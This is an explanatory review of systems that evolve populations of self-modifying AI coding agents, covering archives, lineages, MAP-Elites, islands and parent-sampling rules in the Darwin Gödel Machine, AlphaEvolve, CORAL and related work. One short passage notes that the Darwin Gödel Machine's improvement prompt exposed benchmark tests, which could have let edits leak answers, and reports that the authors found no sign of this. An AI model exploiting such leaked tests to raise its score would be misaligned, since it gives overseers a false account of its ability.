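# Evolving populations of AI agents: archives, lineages and continued improvement

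## What it means to evolve an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal, usually over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, searches a software project's files, changes a few of them and runs the tests. People have designed most agents by hand, but several research groups now use a method that borrows from biological evolution. They store many versions of an agent, pick some to produce modified successors, test the successors and store the ones that work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described one such system in May of that year, and several later systems build on it.

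*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the wish for self-improving programs back through the 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules and tried out the results. EURISKO relied heavily on its user, who read the output and discarded unproductive rules. A system that runs without such a user needs an automatic way to judge whether a change helped, and designs differ widely in what they use for this.

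### The parts of an agent, and what a successor can inherit

Ren and colleagues write an agent's configuration as a pair, (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the weights of a foundation model, a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that the agent calls to decide what to do. The scaffold, Σ, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: its prompts, its memory and the rules for reading and writing it, its tools, and the control logic that determines what happens and in what order. In a coding agent, most of the scaffold is ordinary source code.

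A variant is a version of an agent with its own scaffold and weights. An instance is one running copy of a variant. A thousand instances of the same variant can work on a thousand bug reports at once, each building up its own plan and working notes. Ren and colleagues distinguish this temporary state from the configuration because it normally disappears when the task ends. Suppose one instance discovers halfway through a task that a project's tests only run with a special setting. The next instance starts without that information unless it has been added to the scaffold or trained into the weights.

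A successor can therefore inherit anything in the configuration. Code, prompts and tools are text, so a system can copy them exactly, change a few lines and undo the change later. A successor can also inherit stored memory, such as a file of lessons from earlier tasks, along with any mistakes in it. Changing the weights takes more compute because it requires training the model, but the changes tend to be more stable and to affect everything the agent does. In *SIA* (2026), a successor can inherit changes to both the scaffold and the model's weights. One component reads the complete log of the latest agent's run, including each tool call and answer, and uses it to write the next scaffold.

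### Variation, selection and inheritance

Evolution requires variation (offspring differ from their parents), inheritance (they keep most of what their parents had), and selection (some are more likely than others to leave offspring). With agents, variation comes from editing part of the scaffold, and inheritance comes from copying the rest. Selection comes from test scores, which affect how often a system builds on each variant.

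*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analogy by treating an agent's code and scaffold as its genotype, and the record of its actions and results on each task as its phenotype. The distinction is useful because a child agent inherits the genotype, while tests reveal only the phenotype.

The analogy with biological evolution is weakest for variation. Biological mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. An edit to an agent usually comes from a language model that has read a log of a failure and proposes a repair, so it is an informed guess, but it can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that works well in one setup and confuses the agent in another.

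In a toy model of the easy case, Liu and colleagues represent an agent as a string of L bits. Each bit is a design choice that is either right or wrong, and each task requires k particular bits to be right. An agent with d wrong bits then solves a random task with probability ((L − d)/L)^k. With ten bits, three of them wrong, and two bits per task, the agent solves 49% of tasks. Repairing the wrong bits one at a time raises this to 64%, then 81%, then 100%. Since every repair helps, a simple procedure called hill climbing is enough, provided the scores are accurate. It repeatedly makes one change and keeps it only if the score rises.

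Design choices in real agents interact, so hill climbing can get stuck. For example, an agent might have an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files and a prompt that explains how to use it. This agent solves 40 out of 100 tasks. Replacing the tool with one that edits single lines lowers the score to 30, because the prompt still describes the old tool. Rewriting the prompt for the new tool but keeping the old one lowers the score to 35. Making both changes raises it to 55. A hill climber tries each change separately, rejects both and stays at 40. It has reached a local optimum, a variant that no single available change improves, even though a better variant is two changes away.

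The variant that scored 30 is a stepping stone, because one more edit would have turned it into the best of the four. A system that had stored it could have returned to it. How often such traps occur depends partly on what makes the edits. A language model that detected the connection between the tool and the prompt and changed both together would have reached 55 in one step.

### Proof as the test of a change

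Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a self-improving program that would avoid local optima altogether. One part of the initial program deals with the outside world, in whatever mediocre way its designer provided. The other part, a proof searcher, systematically generates possible rewrites of the program, each paired with a candidate proof about that rewrite. When it finds a valid proof of one particular theorem, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

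The theorem compares two options at a given moment:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

Here u is the utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's lifetime, taking into account the resources used by computation. If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A change that looked good now but blocked something better would fail the comparison, which is why Schmidhuber could prove that each accepted change is globally optimal. This guarantee is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial method of searching for proofs.

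The machine can only reason from its axioms. These must describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources actions use, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond, the initial program and the utility function. For an agent built on a language model, describing the hardware is tedious but possible, because the model is a long series of arithmetic operations. The difficulty is proving that a change is useful. The proof would have to show that a new tool or a reworded prompt makes the model fix more bugs, across bug reports that nobody has formally described, and no known axioms connect a model's learned weights to that kind of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

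Schmidhuber anticipated part of this objection. He argued that uncertainty alone is no obstacle, since the axioms can include probability theory and a proof only has to establish which option is better, without computing the exact value of either. His example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is almost certainly worth the moment it takes. That seems right for edits whose effects one can follow through the code, but most edits to a language-model agent are not like that. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove.

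There is also a limit in principle on any automatic gate that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For each gate, they construct a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, performing badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that requires proof, like Schmidhuber's, never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues state explicitly that the results do not rule out self-improvement.

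### Tests instead of proofs

The alternative is to try the change and measure the result. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that runs a fixed number of candidates under a time limit can find every improvement among them, as long as "improvement" means a higher score on that limited test. Anything the test doesn't measure can get worse, even if no one cheats. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update then speeds up one task enough for it to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five.

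Designers choose how much evidence to require before accepting a change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) stays fairly close to the original idea. It replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement and divides a limited risk of error across the whole series of changes. Stricter certificates let through fewer bad changes, but they also block more good ones and require more checking. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes on far weaker evidence.

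### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. This agent has a foundation model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or replacing their entire contents. The archive, which stores the variants that may become future parents, initially holds only this agent. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent.

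1. **Choose a parent.** The system samples an agent from the archive, with better odds for those that score well and have few working children.

2. **Diagnose a failure.** A model reads the parent's code together with the log of a task it failed, the patch it submitted and the test results. It then proposes one general improvement and writes it up as if it were an issue filed by a user of the software. The main text of the paper attributes this analysis to the parent itself. According to the appendix, a separate model did it, OpenAI's o1, because o1 reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

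3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives that issue as an ordinary programming task, except that the project it has to change is a copy of its own code. The result is the child.

4. **Test the child.** It first attempts ten benchmark tasks, which mainly establish whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it goes on to more. On SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from public software projects, there are 50 further tasks, and another 140 for a child that has solved over 40% so far and ranks among the top two in the archive. The staging saves money, as 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

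5. **Store it if it still works.** A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. The system discards the rest.

The fifth step differs most from the Gödel machine, because a child can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The benchmark score mostly affects an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent later, which is low for a weak agent but not zero. In the example of the two editing tools, the variant that scored 30 would have gone into the archive.

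Over the main run the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The prompt for the diagnosis step includes the benchmark's private tests, which the agent never sees while solving a task, so a proposed edit could in principle have included the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that they read through logs and modifications and found no sign that it had happened. The prompt also includes an instruction to propose improvements that would help with any project, which presumably lowers the risk.

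The DGM is "self-improving" in a restricted sense. Each parent modifies itself with the tools and workflow it inherited, so the code that does the editing changes from one generation to the next. The foundation models' weights stay frozen, so every gain has to come from the scaffold. Agents also can't edit the outer loop, the human-written rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks is also better at editing itself, because self-editing is a coding task.

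Later systems have changed particular steps. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but also makes the procedure that generates improvements editable. Liu and colleagues change the evidence used to decide on an edit. The DGM works from one failed task, while their system can compare an agent's behaviour on two different tasks, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. In the second case, the failing agent studies what the other one did and writes its own version. This is a little like sexual reproduction, except that no code passes between the agents.

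### More copies, repeated edits, and populations

It is easy to confuse an evolving population with two simpler things.

Running more instances of an agent does not change the agent. A hundred copies of one variant will produce a hundred attempts at a problem, and with a good way to pick the best one, the result may be much better than a single try. But later copies inherit nothing from earlier ones, so the hundred-and-first starts exactly where the first did.

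Repeatedly editing one agent accumulates changes along a single line. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly edits its own full codebase to improve its benchmark performance, speed and cost. It has no separate meta agent, the part of a system that modifies agents rather than solving tasks. Zhang and colleagues imitated this approach in a version of the DGM that always modifies the best-scoring agent so far. They also tried a version that always modifies the latest agent that still works. In both versions, each step builds on a single agent, and a weaker variant that has been passed over is never revisited, even if it contains a promising idea.

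Evolving a population means keeping many variants available as parents. In the DGM's pseudocode, one line distinguishes this from editing only the latest agent. The population version adds each working child to the archive, while the other version replaces the archive's contents with that child. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' account for general readers, also emphasizes the freedom to branch off from any agent in the archive.

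A system can evolve a population of agents without self-modification. Zhang and colleagues ran another version in which the original agent made all the edits, to itself and to every descendant. That system still evolves a population, but its editor never improves. Which agents a system keeps and which agent edits them are separate choices, and if an experiment changes both at once, we can't tell which one mattered.

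In practice, these processes overlap. The DGM runs many instances of each variant to test it, and any path through its archive from the first agent to a later one is a series of edits. Some of its agents acquired a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. Such an agent has inherited a real change to its code, and that change makes it use more computation on each problem.

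## The archive: which variants are kept and which are replaced

A store of variants counts as an archive only if an old variant can become a parent again, so several things that hold old agents, or information about them, are not archives.

A version history usually doesn't count as an archive, because the system can't build new variants from the old ones. For example, one version of the DGM only ever edits the latest working agent. If it also saved every earlier agent to disk, a researcher could inspect or rerun any of them, but the system would still have only one possible parent. Backtracking is closer to an archive. Ren and colleagues mention the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s and which lets a program undo changes it has made to itself. This can restore an earlier version, but only by replacing the later one. An archive keeps both available, so the system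 can develop them side by side.

The current population is the set of variants that can reproduce. In the simplest evolutionary algorithms, each generation replaces the previous one, so a variant can reproduce in only one generation. Other systems use a single set as both population and archive.

An agent's memory holds information, which may include whole agents. A note explaining that the new editing tool failed because the prompt still described the old one could be more useful than the failed variant, but a system can't edit the note into a successor. One database can provide both parents and information. In *CUCo* (2026), a system that designs computation and communication code together, the database supplies parents, and a summarizer also searches it for patterns across all generations and adds them to later prompts.

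*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs and reuses stored ones. Each prompt contains one parent program to modify and several others as inspiration, so a stored program can influence successors that don't descend from it.

### Keeping everything that works

The DGM adds every child that can still edit code to its archive and never removes any, so an 80-iteration run can end with up to 81 agents, counting the original. Zhang and colleagues argue for this rule because a stored agent may lead to an improvement long after its discovery.

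Variants take up almost no storage space when they differ only in their scaffolds, which are folders of text. Storage would matter if each variant had its own trained weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 81 full copies would need over 11 terabytes.

The more serious problem is that weak agents dilute the archive. If a system picks uniformly from ten agents, two of them promising, one in five of its attempts starts from a promising agent. With eighty agents and the same two promising ones, only one in forty does. The DGM reduces this problem by picking high scorers more often, but it still starts a small share of its attempts from each weak agent.

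Near-duplicates make dilution worse because they enlarge the archive without adding anything new to build on. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), another system for evolving programs, uses a numerical comparison of the code and a language model's assessment to reject proposals that are too similar to programs it already has. In a test on a single problem, packing circles into a square, this filter did much better than accepting every proposal. The filter also avoids testing near-copies, so having fewer near-duplicates in the archive may not explain the whole gain.

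Even the DGM discards some child agents, and a small repair might have made one of them the best agent so far. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) records every program its agents submit, including failures, along with the test result and the agent's description of the change.

### Keeping the best of each kind

*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) defines quality-diversity algorithms as those that search for the highest-performing solution in each of many behavioural niches. They combine ordinary optimization, which searches for the best solution overall, with novelty search, which selects solutions only for being different.

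Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, presented a simple algorithm of this kind called MAP-Elites.

1. The designer picks a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid.
2. The algorithm generates some random solutions, tests them, and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several land in the same cell, the best one stays.
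3. It then picks a filled cell at random and makes a modified copy of the occupant.
4. It tests the copy. If the matching cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, the copy goes in and the algorithm discards the old occupant.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time or money runs out.

Suppose we sort coding agents by the length of their scaffold (short, medium or long) and by how many tool calls they make per task (few, some or many). That gives a 3 by 3 grid, which starts out empty. Five variants arrive in this order:

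| Variant | Scaffold | Tool calls | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | Few | 40 | Enters an empty cell |
| B | Medium | Few | 50 | Enters an empty cell |
| C | Short | Few | 45 | Replaces A |
| D | Long | Many | 15 | Enters an empty cell |
| E | Medium | Few | 48 | Stays out, because B scores higher |

The grid now looks like this:

| | Few calls | Some calls | Many calls |
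|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | C (45) | empty | empty |
| **Medium** | B (50) | empty | empty |
| **Long** | empty | empty | D (15) |

The archive discards E, although it has the second-highest score of the five variants. It keeps D, which has the lowest score, because no other variant is long and makes many calls. In the default version of MAP-Elites, D is also as likely as B to be the next parent.

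This can be useful because a child can land in a different cell from its parent. For example, an edit that shortens D could produce the best agent in the medium row. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

The grid limits storage to nine agents, however long the run lasts. But the limit grows quickly as features or ranges are added. Four features with ten ranges each would make 10,000 cells, and the problem of dilution would return. The grid also loses ancestors, so once C has replaced A, the system can't go back and try a different edit to A.

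Whether MAP-Elites keeps a stepping stone depends on the features, so the designer has to guess in advance which differences will matter. In the earlier example of the two editing tools, the agent with the new tool and the old prompt scored 30, while its parent scored 40. On a grid of scaffold length and tool calls, the two might well share a cell, and the archive would then keep only the parent. If one feature had been how much of a file the agent rewrites per edit, the child would probably have had its own cell.

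Several systems that evolve programs sort them into cells using features that are easy to compute for any code. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, uses the length of the program and how much its text differs from the rest of the population. Two programs that do exactly the same thing can therefore occupy different cells because one is longer, whereas the original idea was to sort solutions by their behaviour.

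### Islands

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, divides its programs into islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately. In a single pool, a lineage that gets an early lead may soon supply most of the parents, and the others die out before they have been explored much. With separate islands, a lineage can take over only its own island. FunSearch periodically clears the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a strong program from a surviving island.

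A reset can remove an island that started slowly but would have overtaken the others after, say, another hundred edits. Islands may also waste effort by making the same discovery separately.

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database only as inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and islands. Their schematic code adds every tested child program to it, but *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which only top-ranked correct programs are added.

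Other systems have more explicit rules for how islands exchange programs. RankEvolve gives each island its own grid and periodically sends the island's top programs to its neighbours, but never sends the same program twice. CUCo copies each island's best programs to randomly chosen islands, but has one grid for the whole system. AgenticEvolve arranges its islands in a ring and shows each island the best programs from neighbouring islands without copying them. The agent working on the island decides whether to use them.

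Entry to the archive can be selective. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to write rules for what a language model should drop from its cache. In a run with twelve islands and 1,500 iterations, about 12% of the generated programs passed the tests and entered the archive.

### Losing an agent and losing a lineage

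Resetting an island destroys more than removing a single agent. Suppose an agent P has two children, Q and R. If the system removes only P, the line continues, and most of P's code remains in Q and R. The system loses the chance to branch from P again and any of P's code that both children had changed. If it replaces all three with copies of an unrelated agent, it also loses the improvements made in that line, except any that another line has also found.

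The number of stored agents is a poor measure of diversity. Eighty agents that all descend from one recent ancestor may offer fewer real alternatives than ten agents from five old branches. A lineage can also end while its files stay on disk. The files remain useful to anyone investigating what happened, but the search can no longer select those agents as parents.

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, routinely replaces lineages. A fixed number of neural networks train at the same time. Periodically, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and training settings of one that is doing well, alters the settings slightly and continues training. This suits networks with large weights, since storage doesn't grow and weak candidates are replaced instead of trained further. By the test above, though, it has a population but no archive. Overwritten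 weights can't be recovered, and after enough rounds every network may descend from the same one.

Ageing evolution, which Google researchers used to design image classifiers, removes the oldest member of the population at each step, regardless of its score. Before removing it, the system picks a few members at random and adds a modified copy of the best one. In a population of 100, every variant can be copied for 100 steps before it is removed.

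Ageing evolution removes even the best variant once it is the oldest, because scores are noisy. Suppose B in the grid above was lucky and would normally score 44. MAP-Elites keeps B in its cell and rejects better variants until one of them scores above 50. Under ageing evolution, B is soon removed, and its line persists only if its descendants also score well when the system tests them. The designer has to save the best variant somewhere else, and any stepping stone has to prove useful before it is removed.

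### What AlphaEvolve achieved, and how much the store contributed

AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a given problem. Unlike in the DGM, finding better programs doesn't improve the editing, because the language models that edit the programs aren't part of the population. AlphaEvolve is still the best-known demonstration of what can be achieved by combining a stored population with a language model.

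AlphaEvolve's most cited result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. At Google, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and a faster matrix-multiplication routine cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

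Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution was responsible for AlphaEvolve's results by running a version that gave the language model the same initial program every time. This version did clearly worse on both problems they tested, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one), so building on earlier programs helps. But the experiment doesn't compare AlphaEvolve's database with any other retention rule, such as keeping only the single best program, which would also let the system build on earlier ones.

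Later systems with different designs have matched some of these results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system based on islands, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Under matched conditions, it beats OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't isolate the islands' contribution.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives reason to doubt that elaborate archives matter much, at least for this kind of mathematics. One of its baselines generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It draws only on the latest batch and uses scores only to pick the final answer. With a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, including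 two ties. Sampling programs independently, with no inheritance, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four.

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results might change with repetition. They also found that, on one problem, the formulation mattered more than the choice of method. Lower is better on this problem, and all the methods had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method they reran reached 0.3482. If every method can reach the best result that a formulation allows, a better archive can't improve on it. A better archive might matter more on problems where the methods fall further short of that limit.

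Much of a stored population may not be among the best program's ancestors. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems that included OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The chain of parents from the best program back to the first had a median length of six on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most iterations went to branches that contributed no ancestors to the best program.

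The other branches may still have been useful, since their programs can also serve as inspiration in prompts, and nobody can tell in advance which branch will win. The runs also repeated discarded work, which looks harder to justify. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually only a few iterations before. Storing old programs evidently doesn't stop a language model from doing this. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what its parent's lineage has already deleted.

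### CORAL: letting the agents run the archive

All of these retention rules are fixed before the run begins. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the decisions to the agents. One or more coding agents work on a problem for hours, each in its own workspace. They share a folder that contains notes, reusable procedures and scripts called "skills", and every attempt with its score. Each agent decides what to read, test and write down. It can also reset its workspace to any past attempt and continue from there, so the collection of attempts is a true archive.

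This archive keeps weak attempts as freely as the DGM's does, but the instructions steer agents towards the highest-scoring ones. The leaderboard lists the top 20 attempts, and an agent that has gone five attempts without improvement receives a message telling it to study the best ones and restart from the highest scorer. Agents have to search the archive for weaker attempts that might lead to better ones.

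A single CORAL agent had the best or joint-best score on all 11 tasks in a comparison with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, a system that changes its own search strategy during a run. All four systems used Claude Opus 4.6. Qu and colleagues also tried an engineering challenge from Anthropic to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. The best previously known solution took 1,363 cycles. OpenEvolve got the program down to 2,740 cycles, one CORAL agent to 1,350, and four CORAL agents sharing a folder to 1,103.

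The paper also reports that a larger share of CORAL's evaluations improved on the best score so far. It gives the advantage as 2.5 times in one place and three to ten times in others. Against the strongest competitor on each task, the reported figures give an advantage of 1.3 to 6.3 times. Even this comparison favors CORAL, because its agents can test a program privately and fix it before submitting it. Failures that count as evaluations for OpenEvolve may therefore be left out of CORAL's total.

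When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills, its result on the cycle-counting task worsened from 1,350 to 1,601, and its results on two other tasks worsened by less. Four agents sharing a folder beat the best of four agents working alone on all three tasks, so running more agents doesn't fully explain the gain from sharing. In the four-agent run on the cycle-counting task, 36% of attempts built on another agent's work, and 17% of those set a new best, compared with 9% of all attempts. Some of that difference is presumably because agents choose to build on work that already looks good.

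None of this shows that agents manage an archive better than a fixed rule. CORAL chooses parents differently from OpenEvolve, but it also replaces single calls to a language model with long working sessions, and adds private testing, notes and regular prompts to reflect. Any of these could account for much of the gain. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of having agents inspect past attempts instead of using the older systems' retrieval. Testing this would require keeping the agents and their tools the same and changing only which past attempts they can return to: all of them, the best in each cell of a grid, or just the latest few. AgenticEvolve already has most of the parts for such an experiment, since it combines a full record and a grid for each island with agents that decide what to retrieve.

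## Parent sampling: which variants are built on

An archive keeps old variants available, but the parent sampling rule determines which ones the system modifies next. Attempts are expensive, averaging about $275 each in the DGM's main run, and each one used on a neglected variant leaves one fewer for strong variants. Researchers call it exploitation to build on variants that already score well, and exploration to try those that have had little attention.

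### The DGM's rule

Zhang and colleagues compute a weight for each agent from its benchmark score a, between 0 and 1, and the number n of its children that can still edit code:

weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor is an S-shaped curve that rises with the score and equals one half when the score is 0.5. The number 10 sets its steepness. The second factor is 1 for an agent with no working children, 1/2 with one, 1/3 with two, and so on. An agent's probability of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

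Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 22% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 58% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 20% |

A has the highest score but is not the most likely parent, because its nine children bring its weight down almost to that of C, which solves less than half as many tasks. A greedy rule, which always picks the highest score, would choose A every time until a child scored above 0.50.

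The probabilities change quickly. If B's next child, D, works and scores 0.45, it enters the archive with no children and a weight of 0.378, more than the other three combined. D then has a 67% chance of being the next parent, and B's chance falls to 16%. The rule therefore tends to select a promising new variant soon after it enters the archive, then spread selections more widely as that variant has more children.

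Broken children don't count towards n, so an agent with ten broken children and no working ones has the same second factor as an agent with no children. Continuing to build on such agents could waste a fair amount of money, since only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

The system draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. It can draw the same agent more than once. With the three agents above, two draws would pick the same agent 42% of the time. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, presumably because the diagnosis step needs a failed task.

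### Go-Explore

Zhang and colleagues took the idea for their rule from Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for learning tasks in which rewards are rare. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem it calls detachment, in which an algorithm loses track of promising places to explore from. For example, a program playing a video game might get halfway down one corridor, wander off into another, and never return to the first.

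Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping similar ones into cells. It picks a cell by weighted random sampling, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game long considered especially hard for learning algorithms, its mean score was 43,791, against a previous best of 11,618.

*TopoExplore* (2026) gives the original weights in full and adds a term to them. A cell's original weight is higher when three counts are low: how often the algorithm has chosen the cell, how often it has seen it, and how often it has chosen it since doing so last led to a new or better cell. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced the method, cells with few visits are promising because they probably lie near the edge of what the algorithm has explored.

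The third count resets to zero when exploring from a cell leads somewhere new, which makes the cell more likely to be chosen. In the DGM, an agent instead becomes less likely to be chosen after it produces a working child, and a run of failures has no effect.

Go-Explore's original weights did not depend on how well the player was doing, apart from a multiplier for the level reached in Montezuma's Revenge. This was possible partly because the archive kept only the best route to each cell. The variant in *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) can't replace weak entries this way, and it multiplies a visit term by a score term, much as the DGM does. Because the DGM also keeps its weak agents, its sampling rule has to favor strong ones more than it would with a stricter archive.

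The visit term in that variant is 1/√(visits + 1), which falls more slowly than the DGM's 1/(1 + n). If the DGM's rule used the square root, the three agents' probabilities would be 40%, 48% and 12%. I know of no principle for choosing between the two terms. Ecoffet and colleagues found that even when changing the weights helps a lot on one problem, the gain may not carry over to a similar one. Favouring cells with unexplored neighbours greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect on Pitfall, another Atari game.

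### Greedy, tournament and bandit rules

Zhang and colleagues' greedy version of the DGM reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system. The argument for a greedy rule is that good agents are more likely to have good children, but other work also suggests that the top score is a poor predictor of how good a parent's children will be.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same process to produce children from agents in four existing pools. The highest-scoring agent did not give the largest mean improvement in any of the pools. This is only limited evidence against the greedy rule, because a top scorer's children could improve less on average and still be the best available. A top scorer has less room to improve, and its score is more likely to include some luck.

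*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) compares parents by their best descendants instead, which avoids part of this problem. Its language-model agents searched for better algorithms for training language models, keeping three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent was not the one with the best eventual descendant. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower scorer had the better descendant, about what chance would give. But these parents had already passed a selection step, so scores may still help separate them from the rest of the archive, even if they can't rank these parents against each other.

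Several methods soften a greedy rule. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes k-elite selection, which picks at random from the k best, and mixes rules like this with uniform sampling from the whole archive. *ShinkaEvolve* includes a rule that gives the variant ranked r a weight of 1/r^α. Setting α to 0 makes every variant equally likely, and a very large α gives the greedy rule.

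Tournament selection, a standard method in evolutionary computation, draws a few variants at random and picks the best of them. Larger tournaments favour high scorers more strongly. When drawing with replacement, a tournament of two picks a parent from the bottom half of the archive 25% of the time, while a tournament of seven does so less than 1% of the time.

Here is what these rules would do with the same three agents:

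| Rule | A (0.50, nine children) | B (0.40, one child) | C (0.20, no children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| k-elite, k = 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Rank-based, α = 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Tournament of two | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| DGM, first factor only | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| DGM, full rule | 22% | 58% | 20% |

Only the full DGM rule depends on how many children an agent already has. Under most of the others, A would still be the most likely parent after 90 children, just as it is after nine.

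Bandit rules also keep count. They get their name from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between learning about the machines and using the best one. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves programs that play an adversarial game, picks the parent with the highest value of

mean score + c × √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of parent selections so far, n is the number of times this program has been the parent, and c sets how much exploration to do. The second term, an exploration bonus, shrinks each time the system picks the program and slowly grows while the system picks others. This formula is known as an upper confidence bound, or UCB.

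This rule works poorly when the archive grows. The bonus is infinite for a program that has never been a parent, so the rule picks every such program before it returns to any other. If each attempt adds a new program, there is always an untried one, so the rule never picks the same program twice. The result is a single unbranched chain for each initial program, which defeats the purpose of an archive. Adding 1 to each count fixes this, but the choice of parent still depends heavily on c. With a bonus of c × √(ln(total children + 1)/(n + 1)), the rule picks A from the three agents above when c is 0.1, B when it is 0.2 and C when it is 0.5.

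The slot-machine analogy is also imperfect. Playing a machine again improves the estimate of its payout, but modifying an agent again gives information about its children, not about its own score. Some systems therefore choose parents by their descendants' results.

### The moving midpoint

Because the DGM fixes the midpoint at 0.5, the effect of a higher score depends on where the scores lie. An agent that scores 0.20 has a first factor 2.6 times that of an agent that scores 0.10. The same ten-point lead gives a ratio of 1.9 between 0.40 and 0.50, but only 1.02 between 0.85 and 0.95, where the curve is nearly flat. Once every variant scores highly, scores barely affect selection, and the rule mostly favours the agents with the fewest children. This probably had little effect on the original DGM, whose best agents scored 50% on SWE-bench and 38% on the Polyglot tasks used during the run.

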